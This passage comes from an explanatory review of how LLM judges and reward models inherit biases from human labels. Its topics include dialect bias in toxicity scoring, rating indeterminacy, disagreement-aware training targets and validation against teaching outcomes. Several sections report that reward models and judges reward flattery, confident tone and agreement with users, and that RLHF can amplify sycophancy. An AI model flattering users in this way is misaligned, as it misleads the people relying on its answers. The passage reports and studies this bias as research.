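The classifier agreed with annotators more on tweets in African American English, even though it raised five times as many false alarms there. This is probably because annotators had labeled most of those tweets offensive, so calling nearly all of them offensive produced high agreement. Splitting the results by dialect and by label reveals the false alarms. But the 46.3% counts only cases where the classifier was harsher than the annotators, so it can't show whether the annotators were too harsh, and neither can any other comparison with their labels.

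Sap and colleagues also ran the classifier on a separate collection of tweets not selected for rudeness. The average predicted probability of "offensive" was 38.7% for tweets in African American English and 18.5% for those in white-aligned English. The researchers acknowledge that treating this gap as bias assumes the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects.

The makeup of a panel affects its labels, though not always as expected. *Annotators with Attitudes* had 641 people rate the same 15 posts and another 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Annotators' race made no significant difference to how offensive they found posts in African American English. The effect of conservative views mentioned earlier was modest, and for ratings of offensiveness it appeared only in the set of 571 posts. Attitudes mattered much more for posts with anti-Black content, which people found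 less offensive the higher they scored on a scale of racist beliefs (a correlation of −0.51).

The same study compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on the racist-beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of annotators who scored low (0.17). The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the researchers call the analysis a pilot.

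### Dialect in newer models

Newer models show similar patterns, although it is less clear that human labels caused them. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 messages in both standard American English and African American English, with the same content, and asked 19 LLMs whether each was toxic. Eighteen of them labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average. Because the content was matched, the gap can't be explained by one set of messages being ruder, though 20 pairs is a small sample of either dialect.

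Törnberg did not tune these models on toxicity labels, so a judge may have the bias before tuning. Tuning could then reduce the bias if the annotators don't share it, but would reward the judge for keeping it if they do. Törnberg argues that comparing LLM labels with a small human gold standard is unlikely to reveal such effects.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, which learn from people's choices between two chatbot answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers use reward models' scores to train chatbots. When software translated 1,843 test items into African American English, the models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models. All 17 also gave the original answers higher scores than the translated ones.

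That second result may reflect the translation software more than the dialect. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American English, and two showed no clear preference. One set of the translation rules had scored only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have been marking down awkward text.

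### Confidence and flattery in preference labels

People who choose between chatbot answers can share biases about style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked language models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without telling the annotators. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, marked errors and rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, especially in assertive answers.

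Assertiveness correlated with the quality ratings at 0.68. Bias may not explain all of this, since better answers may also sound more confident, and Hosking and colleagues say the direction of cause is hard to determine. The errors that annotators missed are stronger evidence of bias, because whether a statement is false does not depend on its tone. A judge tuned to these error labels would learn to mark fewer errors in confident answers, and new crowdworkers would agree with its labels.

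Models can also exaggerate a preference that people have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and LLM judges on pairs of answers that differed in one stylistic feature. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness and jargon. Researchers can detect this exaggeration, like the classifier's extra false alarms on dialect, by comparing models with people on the right items, but the comparison doesn't reveal the part of a preference that people share with the model.

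The evidence on whether people prefer flattering answers is more mixed than is often assumed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to grade how much chatbot answers in three human preference datasets agreed with users' claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more than the one that agreed less.

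| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Annotators show good judgment when they prefer responses that agree with a valid claim. A preference for agreement with an invalid claim is worrying, and the datasets differ on whether annotators show it. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open website, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

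*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. If raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. Chatbot Arena's large figure fits that prediction, but the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

### What a tuned judge had learned

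Janusko and colleagues' soft prompts, the 32 learned vectors described earlier, show how hard it is to tell what a judge has learned from its labels. With its soft prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the human ratings more than the hosted models GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did on toxicity, stereotyping of the customer and how well the reply suited the customer.

The comparison shows that a small model can learn a particular group's ratings well. It does not show that Qwen is better at recognising toxicity, because Qwen had learned from 9,615 rated replies and the GPT models had only a short rubric. Written instructions could supply much of what the untuned Qwen lacked. Its alpha on toxicity rose from −0.398 to 0.757 when Janusko and colleagues replaced the short rubric with the annotators' longer guideline. They did not try the longer guideline with the GPT models.

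Qwen did not need the written rubric once it had a soft prompt. Training without the rubric raised its alpha by 0.028 on toxicity, 0.042 on stereotyping and 0.082 on suitability. These small gains mean little, because in this test the researchers took whichever of the five digits had the highest probability as the score, instead of having the model generate text freely. But removing the rubric lowered Llama 3.1 8B's alpha on toxicity from 0.752 to 0.583.

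A rubric at least states what the score should mean. Without one, the labels are the only definition the judge has.

The most informative test used ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-generated statements with human toxicity ratings. Tuning improved all four models, and the best Qwen judge reached an alpha of 0.619 on 940 of these statements. This suggests that the soft prompts had learned more than how often each score occurs in the shop conversations. Part of the improvement may come from using the scale properly, since three of the four untuned models had negative alphas. ToxiGen's ratings also come from people, so a judge could do well on both datasets and still overrate the toxicity of harmless text in a dialect, if neither dataset contains much of it or if both groups of annotators overrate it.

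As a control, Janusko and colleagues added random, untrained vectors. The trained vectors did better in nearly every case, so the judges learned from the labels. The researchers conclude that the soft prompts mix knowledge of the task, use of the scale and the annotators' rating policy, and that their experiments cannot separate these.

### Labels also carry the construct

Tuning to human labels can still be worthwhile, because most untuned judges make mistakes that labels can correct. In the earlier example with variances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, an untuned judge that tracks the construct with independent errors of variance 0.3 would correlate with it at 0.79. If tuning removed those errors but taught the judge the whole shared bias, the correlation would rise to 0.85. If the judge's errors had a variance of only 0.1, the same tuning would lower the correlation from 0.91 to 0.85. Tuning helps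 in this example as long as the errors it removes have a larger variance than the bias it adds, so it is riskier for a good judge than for a poor one.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which human labels seem to have helped. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on messages that AI agents had written for users, such as an email requesting a grant. Annotators marked whether each message leaked private information or left out something the task needed, and explained why. The researchers then carefully labelled 60 messages themselves and compared four LLM judges with those labels. They put annotations in the prompt instead of tuning the judges. The table gives the average kappa with the researchers' labels.

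| Source of the verdict | Leaks | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Judges without annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Judges shown annotations of another message for the same task | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Judges also shown annotations of the message itself | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Majority of the annotators | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The middle condition is the most useful because the judges could not copy an answer. They had to apply what people had written about one message to another, and their verdicts moved closer to the researchers' labels. Judges with all the annotations did better on omissions than the annotators' majority. The annotators had seen only the two messages, not the emails and notes behind them, so they could easily miss what both messages left out.

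With only 60 messages, each kappa has a wide margin of error. The researchers' labels are also human judgments, so any view of privacy they share with the annotators would count as correct. Tamber and colleagues argue that human judgment partly defines what a privacy violation is. To the extent that they are right, a widely shared view is part of that definition. It still matters whose view it is, and their annotators were all fluent in English.

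Annotations also made the judges agree more with each other, raising their average kappa on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71. Higher agreement alone would not show that the judges had improved, because biased annotations could raise it too.

### Varied annotators and clearer instructions

Recruiting annotators with different views turns some of the shared bias into disagreement, which teams can see and average out. If only half the pool has the bias in the example, the average rating contains half as much of it, and the variance due to the bias falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The predictions of a model that learns everything repeatable in those ratings then correlate with the construct at 0.95 instead of 0.85. Agreement between annotators may also fall, so a team that selects annotators for high agreement could undo the benefit.

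Majority voting can amplify a bias that most annotators share. If 60% of the pool would mislabel a certain kind of reply, a panel of five will mislabel it by majority 68% of the time. Averages and label shares keep the information in the minority's labels.

Annotators also need to differ in ways that affect their ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, balancing the pool only by race would not have changed the ratings of African American English much, because Black and white annotators rated it about equally. The researchers suggest including people who speak the dialect or know that its features are not inherently toxic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise recommend more representative annotators, and rebalancing the data so that rewards for agreement are not concentrated in cases where users need correcting.

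Clarifying instructions takes little effort and can change labels, as the experiment by Sap and colleagues showed. It works best when the team already knows which bias to warn about, but even then it may not be enough. Hosking and colleagues told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the question, yet the annotators marked answers as less factual when the researchers paired those answers with the wrong question.

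Instructions to models have the same weakness. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma chose between answers using a written constitution that explicitly discourages flattery. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave flattery a positive weight. Unlike a soft prompt, this reward model scored answers on named criteria with weights that could be inspected, so the researchers could see the weight on flattery and replace it with a penalty. The models they then trained were less swayed by users' stated opinions.

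Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features that carry some information about quality, such as length and agreement with the user. If developers penalise only one, training can shift towards the others. A team that removes a judge's preference for long answers should therefore check whether its preference for confident or flattering ones has grown.

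## What happens when an item has more than one defensible label?

Annotators who share a bias agree on a wrong label. On an ambiguous item they disagree, and each side may have a good case.

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot twice when a refund will arrive, and the second time it answers, "As I said, refunds take five days." Five annotators label the reply polite or impolite. Three choose "impolite" because they think "as I said" scolds the customer for asking again. Two choose "polite" because they find the reply accurate and only mildly impatient. All five read the instructions carefully, but the instructions don't mention mild impatience. Each annotator would give the same label next week for the same reason.

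A majority vote turns this 3–2 split into the gold label "impolite", the same label it would give a reply that calls the customer an idiot. Other annotators could easily have voted the other way. If 60% of the pool would call the reply impolite, the majority of a five-person panel will do so 68% of the time, as in the earlier example, and two separate panels will agree only 57% of the time.

If a test set contains many such replies, a judge that always answers "impolite" will match the gold labels on about 68% of them. A judge can do better only by luck or by memorising the votes, because the text doesn't show which panels happened to lean the other way, so rewarding a higher score rewards the judge for guessing who was on each panel.

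Majority votes also overstate agreement. If 80% of the pool favours a label for a reply, a judge trained on the majority votes of five-person panels will tend to be 94% confident in that label.

A label is an error if the annotator would withdraw it after another look. If annotators disagree and would stand by their labels, the item is ambiguous. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues trace this ambiguity to missing context, such as what the chatbot had said earlier, and to an incomplete definition of the quality being rated, such as instructions that don't mention impatience. They call the result "rating indeterminacy".

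### Forced choices and response sets

An annotator may think more than one label is reasonable, but a forced choice records only one. Guerdan and colleagues recommend asking instead for a response set, in which the annotator ticks every label that could reasonably apply. With the labels "toxic" and "acceptable", the response set can be toxic only, acceptable only, or both.

Let $\theta$ stand for the share of people who would give each response set, and let $f$ be the probability that someone who accepts both labels picks "toxic" when forced. Then

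$$P(\text{picks toxic}) = \theta_{\text{toxic only}} + f\,\theta_{\text{both}}$$

Very different opinions can produce the same forced choices. In each row of this invented example, 40% of people pick "toxic".

| Toxic only | Acceptable only | Both | $f$ | Picks toxic when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0% | – | 40% | 40% |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 40% | 70% |
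| 40% | 0% | 60% | 0 | 40% | 100% |

Adding annotators would make the 40% estimate more precise but would not show which row is true. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task tells people what to do when several labels seem right, for instance to choose a clearly defined "maybe".

They describe the missing information with one number, $\beta$, the probability that someone who picked "acceptable" would also accept "toxic". The share of people who accept "toxic" is then 0.4 + 0.6$\beta$. In the three rows, $\beta$ is 0, 0.5 and 1.

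Forcing a single label on ambiguous items can change which judge looks best. Suppose a website has 100 replies, 70 of them clear and 30 ambiguous. Everyone considers both "toxic" and "acceptable" defensible labels for the ambiguous replies, but most people pick "acceptable" when they must choose one, so that becomes the gold label. The website wants to remove any reply for which more than half of people consider "toxic" defensible, which includes all 30. Judge A rates "toxic" as defensible for 6 of the 30 and picks it for 3 when forced to choose. Judge B rates it as defensible for 27 and picks it for 18. Judge A looks better on the gold labels because it matches 27 of the 30, while Judge B matches 12. But Judge B's ratings identify 27 of the 30 replies the website wants to remove, and Judge A's identify only 6.

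| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear replies handled correctly (of 70) | 66 | 66 |
| Ambiguous replies: forced choice matches the gold label (of 30) | 27 | 12 |
| Ambiguous replies: removal decision matches people's (of 30) | 6 | 27 |
| Agreement with the gold labels | 93% | 78% |
| Agreement on what to remove | 72% | 93% |

Someone using standard validation would choose judge A, which would leave most of the ambiguous replies on the website. But which judge does better depends on the removal policy. If the website removed only replies for which "toxic" was the sole reasonable label, and both judges counted "acceptable" as reasonable for all 30 ambiguous replies, they would tie at 96%. Guerdan and colleagues argue that whoever uses the judge should decide how to treat ambiguous replies. When annotators and models must pick one label, that depends on their habits instead.

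### How much difference it makes

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance, fluency and factual consistency, with at least three human ratings per item. In the version of the paper that describes the procedure in detail, they asked each LLM for both a forced choice and a response set, ten times per item. They then picked the best judge according to each of these agreement metrics:

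| What raters give | How the researchers combine it | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Most common label | Percent agreement, Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha |
| Forced choice | Share of raters picking each label | Kullback–Leibler (KL) and Jensen–Shannon divergence, cross-entropy, squared error |
| Response set | Every label that enough raters accept | Coverage |
| Response set | Share of raters accepting each label | Squared error |

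The researchers checked each chosen judge on two later tasks, filtering content and estimating how common a property such as toxicity is. For filtering, they counted how often the judge and people made the same decision.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine commercial LLMs, found that judges chosen by standard agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. In the earlier version, which covered eight, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on toxicity by forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. By response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The final version's example is milder, with the best judge, o3-mini, ranking fourth by forced choice, according to the notes published with the paper's code.

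The main cause is that models resolve ambiguity differently from people and from each other. The estimated $\beta$ for summary fluency ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across LLMs. Selecting judges with metrics based on the most common label led to poor choices even when people's $\beta$ was small. Comparing label shares with KL divergence worked nearly as well as using response sets until people's $\beta$ reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

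However, the datasets in these experiments contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues calculated what people's response sets would have been under different values of $\beta$, taken from the range they measured in LLMs. The 31% is therefore an estimate of how badly standard validation could go wrong, and the typical loss with real annotators could be much smaller.

They also used the same $\beta$ for every item in a task. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, 30% of people would accept "toxic" as a label for a thank-you note that everyone had marked acceptable. Because they defined the later tasks by the same calculated response sets, metrics based on those sets had a built-in advantage.

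Even when the researchers assumed that people never accept more than one label, some choices of judge were still wrong because the judges themselves accepted more than one. On summary fluency, one way of comparing label shares ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and choosing it increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points. On one task about whether one sentence follows from another, selecting by kappa led to the right judge.

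Teams can add a clearly defined "maybe" option or collect response sets. If they already have forced choices, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items was enough in the simulations to choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. If they have only forced choices, they should compare label shares. The earlier version of the paper favours KL divergence, while the notes with the final code recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the choice seems unsettled.

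Some evidence suggests that models use a "maybe" option sensibly. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) gave LLMs an "uncertain" option on questions about court opinions. They chose it more often when three human annotators were split, and for most models, "uncertain" answers accounted for most of the disagreement with people. A forced choice would have turned those answers into agreement or disagreement more or less at random.

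### Other targets for tuning

A team can also change what it tunes the judge to match. One option is the distribution of labels. For the refund reply, the target would be 60% "impolite" and 40% "polite" instead of a single gold label. If $P_H(k)$ is the share of people who chose label $k$ and $P_J(k)$ is the judge's probability for it, training minimises the KL divergence

$$\sum_k P_H(k)\,\log\frac{P_H(k)}{P_J(k)}$$

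The penalty is zero if the judge gives exactly 60% and 40%. If it gives 98% and 2%, the penalty is 0.90, mostly because the judge nearly rules out a label that two in five people chose. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) fine-tunes judges with this objective and perturbs the human distributions during training to make the judges more robust.

Training on each annotator's label separately, with the penalty $-\log P_J(\text{label})$, has the same optimum, so a team doesn't need several labels for every training item. A judge can learn a 60–40 split from single labels on many similar replies, provided it doesn't memorise them.

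For scales, the penalty should depend on how far off the judge was. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, use one that compares cumulative probabilities:

$$\sum_{k}\left(P_J(\text{rating} \le k) - \mathbb{1}[y \le k]\right)^2$$

Here $y$ is the annotator's rating, and the last term is 1 if $y$ is at most $k$ and 0 otherwise. If an annotator gives a reply 4 out of 5, a judge that puts all its probability on 5 gets a penalty of 1, and a judge that puts it all on 1 gets a penalty of 3.

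A label distribution always reflects the judgments of a particular group of people. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a judge should model the preferences of a specified target population. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different annotator pools often disagree about individual items, so a 60–40 split in one pool may be 30–70 in another.

Another option is to predict each annotator's label. The judge receives the text $x_i$ and an identifier for the annotator $a$, and training minimises

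$$-\sum_{i,a} \log P_J(y_{ia} \mid x_i, a)$$

over the labels $y_{ia}$ that the team has collected. This can capture the fact that the same people object to impatience every time, which a distribution loses. It needs enough labels from each person, and it can't directly predict someone who is not in the data.

A team can instead accept a set of labels, so that either label for the refund reply counts as correct. The judge is then no longer penalised for picking the less popular defensible label, but the test is also easier. If annotators tick almost every label, almost any judge will pass. A judge that ticks every label would also do well if the score only checked whether its set contained the right one. Squared error on the share of annotators who accept each label avoids that problem, because it penalises a judge for accepting labels that people reject.

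The best target depends on the judge's purpose. A label distribution suits a survey of what customers think. A moderation system must decide what to do with each reply, so it needs the set of labels people would accept and a policy for ambiguous cases.

### Training on individual annotations

In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) compared training on combined labels with training on each annotator's labels, using three collections of social media posts labelled for hate or offensiveness. For each post, they averaged the probability that the model gave to the gold label over the course of training, and called this average "confidence". They then correlated confidence with the share of annotators who chose the majority label.

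| Dataset | Posts | Labels per post | Correlation, combined labels | Correlation, individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 45,318 | 3.2 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 39,565 | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Multi-Domain Agreement | 10,440 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

A model trained on combined labels was less confident about posts that people disagreed on, although its training data didn't identify those posts. A good model should be less confident about them. If panels would vote for a label only 68% of the time, the model should be 68% confident in that label. Anand and colleagues, though, take the lower confidence as a sign that such models extract too little from subjective data.

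Anand and colleagues next trained DisCo, a model that predicts the label a given annotator would choose for a given post. Overall, DisCo was less confident about minority votes than majority ones. But on posts where the first model's confidence had been below 0.5, DisCo was more confident about the minority votes. They conclude that it learned from votes that majority voting throws away.

That may be right, but selecting the posts this way could produce the same result. When there are only two labels, as in two of the datasets, a confidence below 0.5 means the first model already favoured the minority's label. Any second model that processed the text similarly would favour it too, even if it had learned nothing about individual annotators. A better test would be whether DisCo predicts who will dissent on posts it has not seen. Such predictions are probably hard to learn from the Measuring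 Hate Speech data, where each annotator labelled only about 17 posts.

### Can models predict disagreement?

Later work has mostly found that language models predict the popular label better than they predict how many people will reject it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2026) tested 60 set-ups across three tasks and found that LLMs struggled to predict disagreement. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reach answers that a program can check are better at many tasks, but this kind of reasoning made their predictions of disagreement worse. Simple step-by-step reasoning improved the predictions of models trained on human feedback. According to the paper's 2025 version, the models trained on checkable answers were better at predicting a definite answer, such as the majority label, than a proportion.

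A team that scores judges only against majority labels will not notice this weakness. It matters most if the team wants the judge to pass disputed cases to a person.

A shortage of human labels can't explain all such failures. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences according to whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair, they compared the spread of people's labels with the spread of the probabilities from 29 models, which were split into two groups by size. On pairs drawn from the SNLI dataset, the two measures correlated at 0.39 for the smaller models and 0.28 for the larger ones. On pairs drawn from MNLI, the correlations were −0.01 and 0.13.

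Mickus and colleagues also let the models give sets of labels. A model kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, chosen so that the set would include the reference label at least 90% of the time. Set size tracked human disagreement no better, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.28 on SNLI and −0.01 and 0.18 on MNLI. A set can meet the 90% guarantee and still omit other labels people would defend. But these models had at most about a billion parameters, so the figures may understate what current LLMs can do.

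*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. It compared LLMs with human coders and found that the two disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the humans. Some of this is unavoidable, because any rater will agree less often with a person picked from a divided group. The more informative finding is that different LLMs also disagreed with each other much more on those texts.

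These results are compatible because a set of LLMs can show roughly which texts are disputed without getting the proportion of each label right or disagreeing for the same reasons people do. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that pooling several LLMs can produce label distributions similar to people's, but that the models had their own patterns of judgment and disagreement.

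Tuning can bring a judge's distribution much closer to people's. Lyu and colleagues left the judge's weights unchanged and trained a small correction to its internal state at one layer. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's probabilities and people's label shares. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance over 14 benchmarks fell from 0.565 to 0.352.

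A simpler method, which only transformed the judge's output probabilities, reached 0.377. The distance can therefore fall a lot without the judge getting much better at identifying disputed items. Even a judge that gave every item the same average label shares could sometimes reduce the distance considerably. But the correction by Lyu and colleagues also raised the average correlation with people's combined scores from 0.449 to 0.579, so it improved the ratings of individual items too.

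### When disagreement is carelessness

The main objection to these targets is that not every minority label is worth keeping. Abercrombie and colleagues found that people often change their own labels when they label the same items again. If everyone thinks a reply is acceptable but marks the wrong box 10% of the time, the labels will split about 90–10, and a judge that matches this split has learned to predict mistakes as if they were disagreement.

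Having few labels per item makes this worse. Suppose 80% of the pool would call a reply acceptable and three people label it. The observed share calling it acceptable can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a judge that predicts exactly 80% will be at an average Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.22 from the observed labels. Part of the remaining distance in studies like that of Lyu and colleagues is probably this sampling error. A judge that reduces the distance further on its tuning items may be memorising the labels of the particular people who rated them.

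Majority labels can also change when more people annotate the same items. ChaosNLI collected labels from 100 annotators per item for subsets of SNLI and MNLI, and the new majority label differed from the original on 25% and 32% of items, respectively. Training a model to match the distribution of votes at least reduces the effect of each stray vote, which could otherwise decide the gold label.

The same objection applies to per-annotator training. With enough capacity, a model can memorise one person's mistake on one reply, just as it can memorise a wrong gold label. Anand and colleagues suggest that DisCo may have low confidence in minority votes partly because some of them are noisy.

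### Telling errors from valid disagreement

Asking the same people to label an item again can separate mistakes from stable judgments, which can look identical in a single round. Suppose 100 people label two replies, and 10 of them call each reply toxic. The first reply is harmless and the 10 made a mistake, while the second contains a regional insult that only those 10 recognise. A distribution target would be 90–10 for both. If the 10 people label the replies again after a few weeks, about one of them will still call the first reply toxic, but nearly all will still call the second toxic. The minority is right about the second reply, so discarding rare labels as noise would remove the most useful ones.

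Repeat labels from the same person don't always separate mistakes from considered opinions. People may remember an earlier slip and repeat it, or they may change their minds for good reasons. Misreadings of the instructions and shared biases can also repeat.

Asking annotators to explain their labels can sometimes help separate errors from valid disagreement. *VariErr NLI* (2024) collected an explanation for each label and later had the annotators judge whether the labels and explanations were valid. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it rejected it in this second round. Labels that passed counted as valid variation, even if they conflicted. Annotators who misread the text will often notice on rereading their explanation, but those who misunderstand the task may approve the wrong label again.

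Errors may matter less when choosing between judges than when measuring each judge's performance. The notes for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* report that rankings of judges stayed stable when response sets contained errors, because the errors affect only the human side of the comparison. This is less reassuring for tuned judges, because they may have learned the annotators' recurring mistakes.

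Both checks require extra labels, so it makes sense to use them mainly on items where the first round was split. Some splits will disappear when people correct their mistakes. The refund reply would still be split 3–2, because all five annotators have a reason for their label and would choose it again. The team then has to decide whether mild impatience counts as impolite. If it can, a sentence in the instructions can settle the label for every similar reply. If the team has no view, it should keep both labels, because further votes would only reflect who was on the panel.

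## Does higher agreement track what the labels were meant to measure?

Most studies can check a tuned judge only against more human labels, because nobody has an independent measure of how toxic a reply is. Classroom teaching is an exception, because researchers have both expert ratings of lessons and estimates of how much the teachers' students learned. They can therefore test whether a model that agrees more with the experts is also better at recognising effective teaching.

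### Lessons, ratings and test scores

The National Center for Teacher Effectiveness, a US research project, filmed fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons in four school districts over three years. *Measuring Teaching with LLMs* (Hardy, 2025) reports a total of 1,762 lessons by 317 teachers, with transcripts for 1,600 of the lessons.

Trained raters scored the videos with two rubrics. The Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) has 13 items, such as how well the teacher explains ideas and whether the teacher addresses the cause of students' mistakes. Raters scored each item from 1 to 3 for every seven and a half minutes of a lesson. The 63 MQI raters had backgrounds in mathematics, passed a certification exam and met regularly to keep their standards consistent. At least two of them rated each lesson. The Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) has 12 items on teaching in general,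 such as behaviour management. One of 19 CLASS raters scored each lesson from 1 to 7 every 15 minutes.

The project also calculated value-added scores from state tests and from a low-stakes test of its own. These scores estimate how much a teacher adds to students' learning. Researchers predict each student's end-of-year test result from earlier results and other information about the student and the class, then average the differences between the actual and predicted results for each teacher. If a class is predicted to average 60 points and averages 63, the teacher has added about 3.

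### High agreement, low generalisability

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, trained five encoders (networks that convert text into numbers) to predict the raters' scores from the transcripts, then tested them on whole lessons left out of training. To discourage memorisation, Hardy randomly switched off up to 75% of each network at every training step.

On all 13 MQI items, the encoders' scores correlated more strongly with those of a randomly chosen rater than two raters' scores did with each other. For teacher explanations, the correlation was 0.46 between encoder and rater and 0.27 between raters. A model can average out the errors of individual raters, so this alone is not a sign of overfitting.

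Hardy then looked at generalisability, which measures how well a score would keep teachers in the same order if someone else rated them in a different lesson. It is stricter than reliability as defined earlier, which requires a rating to repeat only with new annotators. In its simpler form,

$$\text{generalisability} = \frac{V_{\text{teacher}}}{V_{\text{teacher}} + V_{\text{lesson}} + V_{\text{teacher} \times \text{rater}} + V_{\text{residual}}}$$

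Here $V_{\text{teacher}}$ is the variance between teachers, $V_{\text{lesson}}$ is the variance between lessons by the same teacher, and $V_{\text{teacher} \times \text{rater}}$ is the variance from raters who favour particular teachers. The formula leaves out raters' overall strictness, because a rater who marks everyone down does not change the order of the teachers.

In human ratings of teacher explanations, differences between teachers accounted for 11.7% of the variance, differences between lessons for 21.3%, and differences in raters' strictness for 22.0%. None came from raters favouring particular teachers, and the remaining 45.0% was residual. Excluding strictness, the generalisability is 11.7 / (100 − 22), or 0.15. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it would take about 11 lessons per teacher to reach 0.65, which classroom observation researchers have used as a target.

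| MQI item | Correlation, two raters | Correlation, encoder and rater | Generalisability, raters | Generalisability, encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple solution methods | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Unclear presentation | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Responding to students' ideas | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Demands of the task | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Links between representations | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
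| Fluent mathematical language | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Imprecise language | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Mathematical generalisations | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Remediation of errors | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Students' questions and reasoning | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Major mathematical errors | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Teacher explanations | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
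| Student explanations | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The encoders had higher generalisability than the raters on eight items and lower generalisability on five. On three of those five, the encoders' generalisability was zero, although the correlations did not indicate a problem.

Although their generalisability was zero, the encoders' scores were not random. They still agreed with the raters' scores about which lessons had better explanations, but showed no lasting difference between teachers. Hardy suggests that the encoders had learned speech patterns that accompany high scores but are not specific to explanations. A plausible reason is that their transcripts did not mark who was speaking. The encoders would therefore have had difficulty telling a teacher's explanation from a student's, and both explanation items had a generalisability of zero.

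Chance may also have contributed. The held-out lessons were a tenth of the total, or about 160. If Hardy drew them at random, only about 30 teachers would have had more than one lesson in the set, which is very few for separating differences between teachers from differences between lessons.

High generalisability doesn't prove validity either, because any consistent trait of a teacher can contribute to it. For the item on unclear presentation, raters have to judge what the teacher was trying to say. Hardy argues that this leaves room for bias, especially among raters unfamiliar with African American English, and found one rater who marked Black teachers much more harshly on it. The encoders had their second-highest generalisability on this item. A prejudice about how a teacher talks would raise that figure, since the teacher talks that way in every lesson.

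Hardy's estimate of how much money encoders could save has the same problem. In one example, an administrator who watches two lessons with help from three encoders rates a teacher as reliably as two administrators who each watch five. The calculation counts every stable difference the encoders find between teachers as useful information, so the saving is real only if those differences are differences in teaching.

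### Correcting a correlation for unreliability

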